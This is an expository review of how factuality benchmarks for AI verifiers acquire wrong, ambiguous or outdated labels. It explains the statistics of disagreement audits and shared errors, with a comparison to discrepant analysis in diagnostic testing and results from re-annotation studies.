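# Auditable, evolving benchmarks for factuality evaluation: separating bad labels from real verification errors

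## What factuality benchmarks measure and how their labels go wrong

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions or claims with stored answers, which researchers use to measure how accurately an AI system states or checks facts. Some of the stored answers are wrong, unclear or out of date, so a correct response can be counted as an error. The score alone doesn't show when this has happened.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, propose making a benchmark's stored answers revisable. Under their audit-then-score protocol, a system can dispute an answer with evidence, and an auditor rules on the dispute before scoring. How much this helps depends on how many recorded errors are due to wrong benchmark answers, and on whether auditors can distinguish these from the system's own errors.

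### Answering questions and checking claims

The simpler task is to answer a question. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the stored answer is Michio Sugeno. The questions are deliberately narrow so that each has one right answer. The writers could not simply ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of their law firm are both right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. Later benchmarks follow similar rules. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes questions that each target one fact and have one distinct answer supported by Wikipedia.

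The other task is to check a claim that somebody else has made, and a system that does this is called a verifier. In the narrower version, the verifier receives a claim and a document and decides whether the document supports the claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the two possible verdicts "attributable" and "not attributable". *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

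In the wider version, the verifier has to search the literature itself. Huang and colleagues take their claims from "deep research reports", which are long syntheses that AI agents compile from web searches. The possible labels are supported, inconclusive and contradictory. If one part of a sentence is contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label.

The same claim can pass under one version and fail under the other, since a document can support a false claim. Huang and colleagues chose the wider version because a cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Question answering and document checking are both still used. The test suite in *Thomson* (2026) pairs a cleaned version of SimpleQA with a test of whether long answers stay within a supplied text.

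### Label once, then score

SimpleQA shows how most of these datasets are made. One annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing that answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed, or if the person checking doubted that it had a single, lasting answer. The remaining answers became the reference labels, meaning the answers or verdicts that scoring treats as correct.

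From then on, scoring requires no judgement about the world. For a verifier *M* and *N* items, the score is the share of items on which the verdict ŷ equals the stored label *y*:

$$\text{Score}(M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Huang and colleagues call this the annotate-once-then-score pipeline. For free-text answers, a language model usually does the matching. Under a prompt for SimpleQA in *Cortex* (2026), the grader compares the predicted answer with "the gold target" and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader can't mark the target itself as wrong. So a system loses credit for a right answer that doesn't match a wrong target, and earns credit when its answer contains the same mistake as the target.

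SimpleQA's question writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. This rule was meant to make the benchmark difficult, but a question with a wrong stored answer passes easily, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The independent second answer should catch many of these cases, but a later check by a third annotator showed that some faulty questions remained.

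### Faults in the items and labels

A data artifact is a fault in the benchmark that looks like a model error. The simplest kind is a wrong label. In Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers, the claim that abacus computing doesn't need large amounts of energy is labeled "false". *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar case from question answering, where the stored answer for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche" and the correct one was "Mestizos".

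An ambiguous claim has more than one fair reading, and the label fits only one of them. Factcheck-Bench marks as true the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. That is correct for the Japanese company, but the brand began with an American dairy store in 1939. Huang and colleagues changed the label to false, which seems a doubtful fix because it penalises verifiers that take the claim to be about the Japanese company. Adding "in Japan" to the claim would have removed the ambiguity. Ambiguity can also depend on what the reader knows. Seo and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted a statement because it took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same football club. An annotator who had never heard the nickname could reasonably have rejected the statement.

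Some sentences contain nothing to verify. Seo and colleagues found "This is not considered overpopulation" in their collection, where the statement alone doesn't make clear what "this" refers to. ExpertQA, which pairs experts' questions with answers from language models, has a factuality label on a sentence that only advises the user to narrow down the question.

In other items, the evidence does not support the label. SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with paper abstracts, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer and labels it "true". The abstract reports no convincing association for common variants of the gene, but it also reports an odds ratio of 2.26 for a rare variant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 5.15. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the rare variant is associated with breast cancer, so the abstract does not support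 the claim that the gene has no association.

Some benchmark answers were correct when written but are now outdated. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019. Scientific claims are harder to judge. SciFact marks as true a claim that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, but Huang and colleagues point to newer studies, with longer follow-up, that report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. These studies cover broader outcomes, such as high blood pressure, than the "serious events" in the claim. SciFact's labels also describe what a given abstract supports, so this label is outdated only if it is read as a verdict on the wider literature. Whether an item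 counts as faulty can therefore depend on whether the benchmark checks claims against a given source or against the wider evidence.

The last kind is an incomplete list of accepted answers. SimpleQA asked about the showing of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce at the Pacific National Exhibition, but the car was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) points out that a request such as "name three cities in Europe" has many completely different correct answers. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) worked with questions whose answers are lists of Wikipedia pages. They found that the stored lists omitted some correct entries and included some entries that the evidence did not fully justify. They marked an entry "debatable" and left it out of the scoring when there were good arguments on both sides.

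An overly precise label can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, just as a missing answer can. SimpleQA's grading prompt required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the stored answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with explicit ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, it stores 33.7738 and accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022, so 33.78 now passes, though it would have failed under the old rule.

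These faults need different repairs. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates annotators' errors from ambiguous instructions and from "impossibility", where the item lacks the information needed to label it. Its other two sources of trouble are subjectivity and the use of the wrong annotators, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences. Retraining annotators can reduce careless mistakes, but it does not solve the problem with the sentence about overpopulation.

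A genuine verification failure occurs when the label is right and the verifier is wrong. Huang and colleagues planted false claims that can cause such failures. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped two citations, so that a sentence credits a 2025 paper's finding to a different paper from 2012. A verifier that accepts the sentence because both papers are on the right topic has failed, and correcting the benchmark would not change that. In the overall score, this verifier loses as many points as one that judged the abacus claim correctly but was marked wrong because of a bad label.

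"Artifact" also has another common meaning in this literature. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) uses it for patterns in crowd workers' sentences that let a model guess the label without looking at the evidence. Schuster and colleagues trained a model on FEVER's claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of phrases such as "did not" were in claims labeled "refuted". Designers still test for such cues, as *SEA-NLI* (2026) does. These cues are a defect, but a benchmark can have them even if all its labels are correct. Here, "data artifact" means only a fault in an item or its label.

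### Why agreement between annotators is not enough

People usually defend a set of labels by pointing out that the annotators agreed. Thorne and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.6841 for FEVER, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This suggests that the labels are reliable, meaning that other annotators would probably give similar ones. Reliability is separate from validity, which means that the labels are correct. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can agree while they misread a concept in the same way or share a flawed assumption. Several of the ten researchers they interviewed knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expect it.

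Two people who rely on the same source will repeat its mistakes, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions. Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring sources from two different websites for each question, but that helps only if somebody notices when the sources conflict. In a later check, they still found a question about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, for which Wikipedia and history.com give different dates.

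Annotators also defer to one another. In a pilot for their benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that annotators worked more slowly and made more errors when their expertise was even slightly mismatched to the report, as when a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models checked a report on retrieval systems. Second annotators in this position often went along with the first or made the same superficial judgement, so agreement rose without any gain in correctness. Huang and colleagues give no figures for this, so the pilot doesn't show how often it happens.

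*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels of annotators who rated the same items. Each panel was internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, but the same automated judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. This shows that two panels can each pass a check on internal consistency without being interchangeable. The result comes from a single dataset and does not establish which panel, if either, was right.

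When many annotators disagree about an item, the item or the instructions may well be at fault, but Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated such disagreement as bad work and refused to pay. Majority voting also hides the problem, because it keeps a single label and no record of the disagreement.

### What "auditable" and "evolving" mean

*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a well-known dataset that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Its compiler grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is sensible for deciding what to eat, but kept no record of which ones they were. A researcher who doubts a "poisonous" label today cannot tell from the dataset whether the guide listed the mushroom as poisonous or gave no verdict.

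An auditable label avoids this. It comes with a rationale (the recorded evidence and reasoning behind the label), a source that sceptics can open, and a record of who changed the label, when and why. SciFact stores the sentences that are meant to justify each verdict of support or refutation, so reviewers could compare the CHEK2 label with its evidence and see that the two didn't match. ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench store no such rationale for each claim, so reviewers had to judge disputed claims afresh. Huang and colleagues concede that many of those disputes are difficult to settle conclusively.

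A written rationale can also show the choices behind a label. Högberg and colleagues argue that every "ground truth" results from human choices about sources, categories and who gets to decide, and that treating experts as oracles conceals those choices. This hardly matters for the abacus, but much of the dispute over the ADHD claim is about whether the label refers to one abstract or to the whole literature. A rationale would at least make that choice explicit.

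In the design of Huang and colleagues, "evolving" refers to the labels. The claim and its context stay the same, while the label and rationale can change. The maintainers publish each change in a log and number each version of the benchmark. A verifier's score can change even when the verifier has not, so a score means little without the benchmark version. Other benchmarks change mostly by adding questions. Dynabench collects new items that current models get wrong, and RealTime QA regularly asks about recent news. FreshQA is closer to Huang and colleagues' design because its maintainers commit to regular updates, but they make these to keep up with a changing world, not to correct answers shown to have been wrong all along.

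## What statistics says about wrong labels and selective rechecking

When a verifier and a reference label give different verdicts on a claim, at least one of them is wrong. If only two verdicts are possible, exactly one is. Simple algebra shows how often the label is wrong in these cases, and how rechecking only the disputed claims changes the verifier's score.

### When label errors fall at random

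Let *a* be the verifier's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose for now that the errors are independent, so the verifier is no more likely to slip on a mislabeled claim than on any other. It then matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong verdict to give. The observed accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

Disagreements arise when the verifier is right and the label wrong, which happens on a share *ae* of the claims, or the other way round, on a share (1−*a*)(1−*e*). So the fraction of disagreements that are label errors is

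$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)(1-e)}$$

Suppose one label in ten is wrong. A verifier with a true accuracy of 70% disagrees with 34% of the labels, and about 21% of those disagreements are label errors (0.07 out of 0.34). A verifier with a true accuracy of 95% disagrees with 14% of the labels, but about 68% of those disagreements are label errors (0.095 out of 0.14). Label errors make up more than half of the disagreements once the verifier is more accurate than the labels, which here means above 90%. Counting every disagreement as a verifier error is therefore tolerable when verifiers are weak, but it becomes a bad shortcut as they improve.

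The fault rate among disputed items is also a poor estimate of the fault rate of the whole benchmark (68% against 10% in the last example). *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which most models agreed on an answer other than the stored one. Of about 1,000 flags checked, 238 were wrong labels and 653 were false alarms. The paper treats the 23.8% that were wrong labels as the precision of the flags and does not extrapolate it to the full benchmarks.

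Independent label noise does not change which verifier is better on average. The formula for observed accuracy can be rearranged as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With *e* at 0.10, the multiplier is 0.8, so every verifier's lead over random guessing shrinks by a fifth. The verifiers with true accuracies of 70% and 95% score 66% and 86%, which reduces the gap from 25 points to 20. The multiplier stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, so the expected ranking doesn't change. On a finite set of claims, chance can still reverse the ranking of two close verifiers, and the smaller gap makes this more likely. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 1.56 times as many claims (1/0.8²).

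Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the shrinkage. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general version, in which human checkers approve right answers with one probability and wrong answers with another. Subtracting the probability of approving a wrong answer from the observed score, then dividing by the difference between the two probabilities, gives the true accuracy. In the example above, (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 gives 95%. But the error rates have to come from a source other than the benchmark's own labels, and adding more claims with the same kind of labels doesn't reduce the bias.

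For free-text questions the numbers differ a little, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label by chance. Observed accuracy is close to *a*(1−*e*), so with one wrong label in ten, gaps in accuracy shrink by a tenth.

### When the verifier and the label share errors

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. An obscure claim is hard for annotators and verifiers alike, and both may have picked up the same mistake from the same web page. Let *s* be the share of claims with a shared error, where the verifier and the label are both wrong in the same way. With two verdicts, and whatever the pattern of errors, the observed accuracy is

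$$a - e + 2s$$

This is because each wrong label without a shared error (a share *e* − *s*) counts a correct verdict as wrong, while each shared error counts a wrong verdict as correct. If the errors are independent, *s* equals (1−*a*)*e*.

Wrong labels can change rankings because the label error rate, *e*, is the same for every verifier on a benchmark, but the fraction of those errors that a verifier shares, *s*, varies. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, verifier A has a true accuracy of 92%, and verifier B has a true accuracy of 88%. If A shares none of the label errors and B shares half of them, A scores 82% and B scores 88%, so B ranks higher even though its true accuracy is four points lower.

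Such effects are easiest to see when a model has produced the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case study in which one model, the judge, provided the answer key for scoring other models. Each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. For some judges, the inflation was especially large for models from the same provider. Models better than the judge scored below their true accuracy.

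*False Confidence* (2026) found a similar inflation in medical imaging, where models outline neck bones. It scored the same predictions on 76 images twice, using a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match. The predictions scored 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against another model's outlines. Both models had trained partly on the same expert labels, so their outlines resembled each other more than either model's resembled the true outlines.

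Human labels can have this problem too, if the verifier was trained on labels of the same kind. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, points out that when label errors are common and all go in the same direction, a model learns the mistaken convention and applies it with high confidence. The usual automated search for label errors then misses them, because it looks for labels to which a trained model assigns low probability.

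Faults can also favour some models without any shared training data. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level question set Humanity's Last Exam, warns that faulty items concentrated in certain subjects may favour some model families over others. That warning is hypothetical, but Seo and colleagues did see verifiers change rank on ClearFacts, their cleaned set of claims.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

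A disagreement audit rechecks only the items on which a model and the reference label differ, which is an efficient way to find bad labels. In the example of the 95% accurate verifier with independent errors, the disagreements make up 14% of the claims but contain 95% of the wrong labels. A random sample of the same size would contain about 14% of them.

Scoring the same model against the corrected labels is a problem because its score can only rise or stay the same, however good or bad the auditor is. The score rises whenever the auditor sides with the model, since a disagreement becomes an agreement, and doesn't change when the auditor sides with the label. No agreement can become a disagreement, because nobody has rechecked the agreements.

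Now suppose that the auditor is perfect. Correcting every label error among the disagreements adds *e* − *s* to the observed accuracy of *a* − *e* + 2*s*, which gives

$$a + s$$

The verifier gets credit for everything it judged correctly and keeps its undeserved credit for the errors it shares with the labels. How much extra credit it keeps depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with the wrong labels. The table shows two benchmarks of 1,000 claims, each with 100 wrong labels, and a verifier whose true accuracy on each is 80%.

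| | Independent errors | All label errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier right, label right | 720 | 800 |
| Verifier right, label wrong | 80 | 0 |
| Verifier wrong, label right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Score before the audit | 74% | 90% |
| Score after a perfect audit | 82% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |

With independent errors, the audit does well. It removes 80 of the 100 wrong labels and moves the score from six points too low to two points too high. With fully shared errors, the auditor rechecks 100 disputed claims and correctly upholds the label every time. This makes the benchmark look clean, although one label in ten is wrong. A verifier with 90% accuracy would produce the same disagreements and rulings on a benchmark with perfect labels.

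The score is off by the difference between *e* and 2*s* before the audit, and by *s* afterwards. A perfect audit therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if less than a third of the label errors are shared. If the errors are independent, this condition holds for any verifier that is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the disagreements alone aren't enough to determine whether it holds.

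A careless auditor inflates the score further by excusing genuine verification failures. Take the 70% verifier from earlier, with independent errors and one wrong label in ten. A perfect audit raises its score from 66% to 73%, while an auditor who settles every dispute by tossing a coin raises it to 83%. A large gain therefore doesn't show that the audit was good. A breakdown of the rulings, such as the one Huang and colleagues give for their own experiment, is more useful.

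Using a second AI model as the auditor doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how general language models and models built specifically for judging graded work against a rubric. Even at high effort settings, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised models. The paper couldn't determine how much of this overlap came from similar training and how much from unstated conventions among the human raters who supplied the labels. Either cause would be a problem for an audit, because the auditor would tend to approve the challenger's mistakes.

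After a perfect audit, the only wrong labels left are those the challenger agrees with, which can also put later models at a disadvantage. In the independent case in the table, 20 wrong labels remain and the challenger earns a point on each. A later verifier that is also 80% accurate, but whose errors are unrelated to the challenger's, would match only about four of them and score 78.8% against the challenger's 82%. In the shared case, a later verifier with a true accuracy of 88% that judges all 100 mislabeled claims correctly would score 78% against the challenger's 90%, even though its true accuracy is eight points higher.

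Letting the later verifier raise its own objections would expose these labels, but the maintainers would then have to rescore the first challenger on the new version. Errors that all the challengers share would remain even after many rounds.

Disagreement audits are still useful for repairing a benchmark. In the independent case, they reduce the label error rate from 10% to 2%. But they can't provide a fair score for the model whose disagreements determined which labels were rechecked.

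### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers argued over the same problem in the 1990s. A standard test for chlamydia was cell culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacterium from a specimen. Culture hardly ever gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. Newer tests that detect the bacterium's DNA were probably more sensitive, which meant that many of their apparent false positives were real infections that culture had missed. Laboratories therefore ran a third test, the "resolver", on the specimens where the new test and culture disagreed, and then recalculated the new test's accuracy. The practice became known as discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution.

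Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, trace the method back to at least 1984 and list its use for tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections. They work through data from 324 patients at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The immunoassay under evaluation detected 20 of the 23 infections found by culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. The immunoassay and culture disagreed on ten specimens. After a DNA test resolved these, the immunoassay's sensitivity rose to 92.3% (24 of 26).

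Discrepant analysis would not have retested the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests, but this study had DNA results for them, and two were positive. When Alonzo and Pepe counted a specimen as infected if either culture or the DNA test was positive, the sensitivity fell to 82.8% (24 out of 29). Two of the three extra infections were these shared misses, and the third was a culture-positive specimen that the DNA test had not confirmed. Even two misses in 294 matter because there were fewer than 30 infections in all. With nine shared misses instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

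A. Hadgu first criticised discrepant analysis in *The Lancet* in 1996. A later article, *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1999), called the method "profoundly flawed and unscientific" because the new test helps decide who counts as infected and is then graded on the result. This objection doesn't depend on the size of the bias, which others worked out. According to Alonzo and Pepe, several researchers, including Lipman and Astles, used algebra and numerical examples to show that estimates of sensitivity and specificity are both too high, even when the resolver is perfect.

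The most substantial defence of discrepant analysis came from Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. They compared it with the realistic alternative of continuing to rely on culture alone. They found that, under conditions typical of chlamydia testing, the bias in specificity was small and generally less than with culture alone. Their findings for sensitivity were less reassuring because they depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower. Hadgu disputed the claim about specificity and gave an example in which discrepant analysis overestimated both measures by a clinically important amount.

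The patient data are more favorable to Green and colleagues on this point. Specificity was 99.0% both after discrepant analysis and under the standard that Alonzo and Pepe proposed, because a few missed infections make little difference among almost 300 uninfected people, though they change sensitivity a great deal. A factuality benchmark in which most claims are true has the same imbalance. A verifier's overall score may be nearly right while its measured ability to catch false claims is much too high.

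Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, concluded that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but may move them either closer to the truth or further from it. Estimates made without it can also be very poor. They cite a hypothetical case in which errors in the reference test make a true sensitivity of 98% look like 67.1%.

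In its nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration tells manufacturers not to use results revised by discrepant resolution to estimate a test's performance. The agency says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect resolver.

Its worked example has 220 patients. The new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. Resolving the nine disagreements raises the apparent agreement to 219, or 99.5%. The new test is right about only 212 patients, or 96.4%, and both tests are wrong about seven others, which together make the 219 given by the formula *a* + *s*. Those seven are almost half of the comparison test's 15 errors, well over the one-third limit, so the resolved figure is further from the truth than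 the original one, as the algebra predicts.

The new test was right on eight of the nine retests and the comparison test on one. The FDA allows the inference that the new test is right more often, but the retests don't show by how much. Even that inference requires a trustworthy resolver. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) reviewed studies that used DNA-based tests to settle disputes involving a DNA-based stool test, and did not accept the resolvers as independent. When the stool test was positive and the standard methods were negative, the resolvers generally agreed with the stool test, as the reviewers had expected. When the stool test was negative and the standard methods were positive, the resolvers more often agreed with the standard methods, so the bias did not affect every result.

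Practice since then has been mixed. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) reports the results of further tests on the discrepancies but does not revise the performance figures. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) still gives a sensitivity of 100.0% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution". *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests* (2019), a systematic review, warns that published estimates for chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests may be too high for this reason.

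### Checking the agreements too

The most direct remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. If a fraction *q* of the sampled agreements are shared errors, then *q* times the overall agreement rate estimates *s*, the share of all items that are shared errors. Subtracting this estimate from the audited score removes the bias, apart from sampling error.

The sample needn't be enormous. Consider again 1,000 claims and a verifier that matches 860 of the labels. Suppose the maintainers want to be 95% confident that shared errors affect no more than 1% of all claims. That means at most 10 of the 860 agreements, or a rate *q* of about 1.16%. If the true rate were that high, the chance of finding no shared errors in *m* random checks would be (1−*q*)^*m*, so they need

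$$(1 - 0.0116)^m \le 0.05$$

This gives *m* = 257. If none of the 257 sampled agreements is a shared error, the true accuracy on these claims is at most one point below the audited score, assuming the rechecks are correct. Because the sample comes from only 860 claims, about 220 checks are enough. One shared error in a sample of 257 would raise the upper limit on *s* to about 1.6%, and bringing it back down to 1% would take a sample of roughly 400.

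Including the 140 disagreements, the basic plan requires 397 rechecks instead of 1,000. This reduction matters because a full review can be very slow. The one described in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* took seven annotators about two years.

Hawkins and colleagues worked out the corresponding estimates and standard errors for medical tests. In their invented example, two tests sort 3,000 specimens into four groups, one for each combination of positive and negative results. A perfect resolver test then checks 200 specimens from each group, and the results are weighted by group size. The estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with 90% when the imperfect reference test is taken as the truth. Reaching the same precision without sorting the specimens first would take about 1,450 resolver tests instead of 800.

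Random sampling determines which items are rechecked, but the old label or the model's verdict can still sway the annotators who recheck them. Blinded re-annotation prevents this by having annotators label each item afresh without seeing either. The sampled agreements and the disagreements should also be mixed together so that annotators don't know which labels have been challenged. Blinding doesn't help if the annotators rely on the same faulty source as the original label.

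When blinding is impractical, researchers can still inspect disagreements without using the findings to change the scores. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a paper on checking answers against a reference, reports such an inspection of 80 disputed cases from four benchmarks. The inspectors, who could see both the benchmark label and the model's verdict, sorted the cases into verifier errors, unclear references, questions with several valid answers and probable label faults. The reported scores still use the original labels.

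A more ambitious remedy is a separate reference standard, which the model under test has no part in creating. Alonzo and Pepe proposed combining several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. In their chlamydia example, they counted a specimen as infected if either culture or the DNA test was positive. That rule suits chlamydia because both tests rarely give false positives. It would work poorly for factual claims if one of the sources often supported false ones. The FDA suggests that an expert panel can construct such a standard, ideally before anyone collects the specimens. For a benchmark, this would mean deciding on the acceptable sources and the rule for combining them before seeing any model's objections.

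Latent class analysis is a statistical method for inferring the truth from how several fallible judges agree, without rechecking their answers. In its basic form, it assumes that the judges err independently, and it can fail when they don't. Alonzo and Pepe illustrate this with a disease that affects half of the patients and three tests that each miss the same fifth of the infected ones. All three tests are positive for 40% of the patients and negative for the other 60%. The results would be the same if 40% of the patients were infected and all three tests were perfect.

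## What re-annotation studies find when model and label disagree

The share of a verifier's disagreements that are label errors depends on how accurate the verifier and the labels are, which nobody knows in advance for a real benchmark. To find out, researchers have to judge the disputed items again. Studies that did this found fault with between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the disputed labels. The results vary partly because some benchmarks are worse than others, but also because the studies differ in which disputes they examined, who judged them and how they handled unclear cases.

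### Choosing and judging the disputed items

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used the simplest design in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They drew 160 items from each of four datasets labeled for whether a short text is consistent with a source. Four language models, each given four different prompts, estimated the probability that each text was consistent, and the average estimate determined the verdict. When the verdict differed from the label, two of the paper's authors judged the item separately, without seeing the label or the verdict, and then discussed any differences. They kept the original label when the verdict matched it.

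Seo and colleagues filtered the disagreements between models and labels before sending them to annotators. Four language models checked 1,749 items from 14 datasets, and at least one model contradicted the label on about 40% of them. Three model judges then examined the written reasoning behind these verdicts, one for completeness, one for logical coherence and one for unjustified steps. Only the 344 items that passed all three judges went to the annotators.

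Five of the authors reviewed these items, with two people on each. Each reviewer judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable. An item counted as mislabeled if both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, as a model error if both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, and as ambiguous otherwise.

This procedure can't be blind, because the annotators are marking the model's argument. Reading a well-argued case against the label first may make them easier to convince than if they had started with the document. The items were also hard to judge. The paired annotators agreed on only 52.4% of them at first, and a second round had to revisit 171 cases to rule out simple mistakes.

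Blinding doesn't make annotators accurate, though. Nahum and colleagues' two experts agreed on 75.7% of items before their discussion and 93.2% afterwards, but they may have agreed on some wrong answers. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to check answers against documents that were often very long. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

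### How often the label was wrong

Nahum and colleagues found wrong labels on 6.2% to 21.2% of the items, depending on the dataset. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Dataset | Type of text | Disputed, out of 160 | Label wrong | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue replies | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| MNBM | Summaries | 63 | 27 | 43% |
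| PAWS | Paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |

Some labels were plainly wrong. In BEGIN, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "inconsistent" with a source that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. Across the four datasets, the experts rejected the label in 84 of 182 disputes, or 46%, so the models were wrong slightly more often than the labels. But when the models put more than 95% probability on the opposite verdict, over two-thirds of the labels were wrong.

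Seo and colleagues inspected 344 items on which a model and the label disagreed, and found that 117 were mislabeled (34%), 159 were ambiguous (46%) and 68 were model errors (20%). These items had already passed a filter for sound model reasoning. The filter had discarded roughly 350 other disputes because the reasoning was poor, and their labels stayed as they were. If the models were wrong in all of those, model errors made up about 60% of all disputes and mislabeled items about 17%. Some of the discarded verdicts were probably right despite their poor reasoning, so the true share of mislabeled items may be higher than 17%.

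Both studies found that the corrections changed which models ranked highest. Nahum and colleagues ranked nine models by how well their scores separated consistent texts from inconsistent ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the corrected labels, GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second to eighth. It had trained on other items from the same four datasets, so it had probably learned some of the labels' mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them.

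GPT-4's gain is harder to interpret because GPT-4 was one of the four models whose disagreements with the labels determined which ones the experts rechecked, and this kind of audit favors the models used for flagging. GPT-4o was not used for flagging and still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, which suggests a real improvement, although a model from the same company may well share some of GPT-4's errors.

Seo and colleagues dealt with this problem by leaving their four flagging models out of the ranking. Among the remaining nine, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents, fell the most, from second place to fifth. Its macro F1 (a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the two verdicts) rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but that of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. On the ambiguous items alone, scored with their original labels, MiniCheck got 30.9 and o1 got 9.4.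 So part of MiniCheck's earlier advantage came from items where the opposite verdict was also defensible.

But a score of 9.4 is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the selection of items affected it. An item could enter the ambiguous set only if a large general-purpose model had produced a good argument against its label, and o1 is closely related to o3-mini, one of the four models used for this. Removing or relabeling such items helps any model that reasons like those four, even if the four are absent from the ranking. MiniCheck's fall is therefore partly a correction and perhaps partly a product of the method.

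### A stricter standard for RAGTruth

The corrections by Seo and colleagues mostly favored the statements under test, so the original annotators had apparently rejected too many. The number of items labeled "not attributable" fell from 869 to 693, while the number labeled "attributable" rose from 872 to 897, even though ambiguous items were removed from both groups.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *RT4CHART*, where they re-annotated the 2,675 test answers in RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents. The original annotators had marked hallucinations, meaning passages that the documents contradict or don't support. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found 1.68 times as many answers with hallucinations and 3.1 times as many hallucinated passages.

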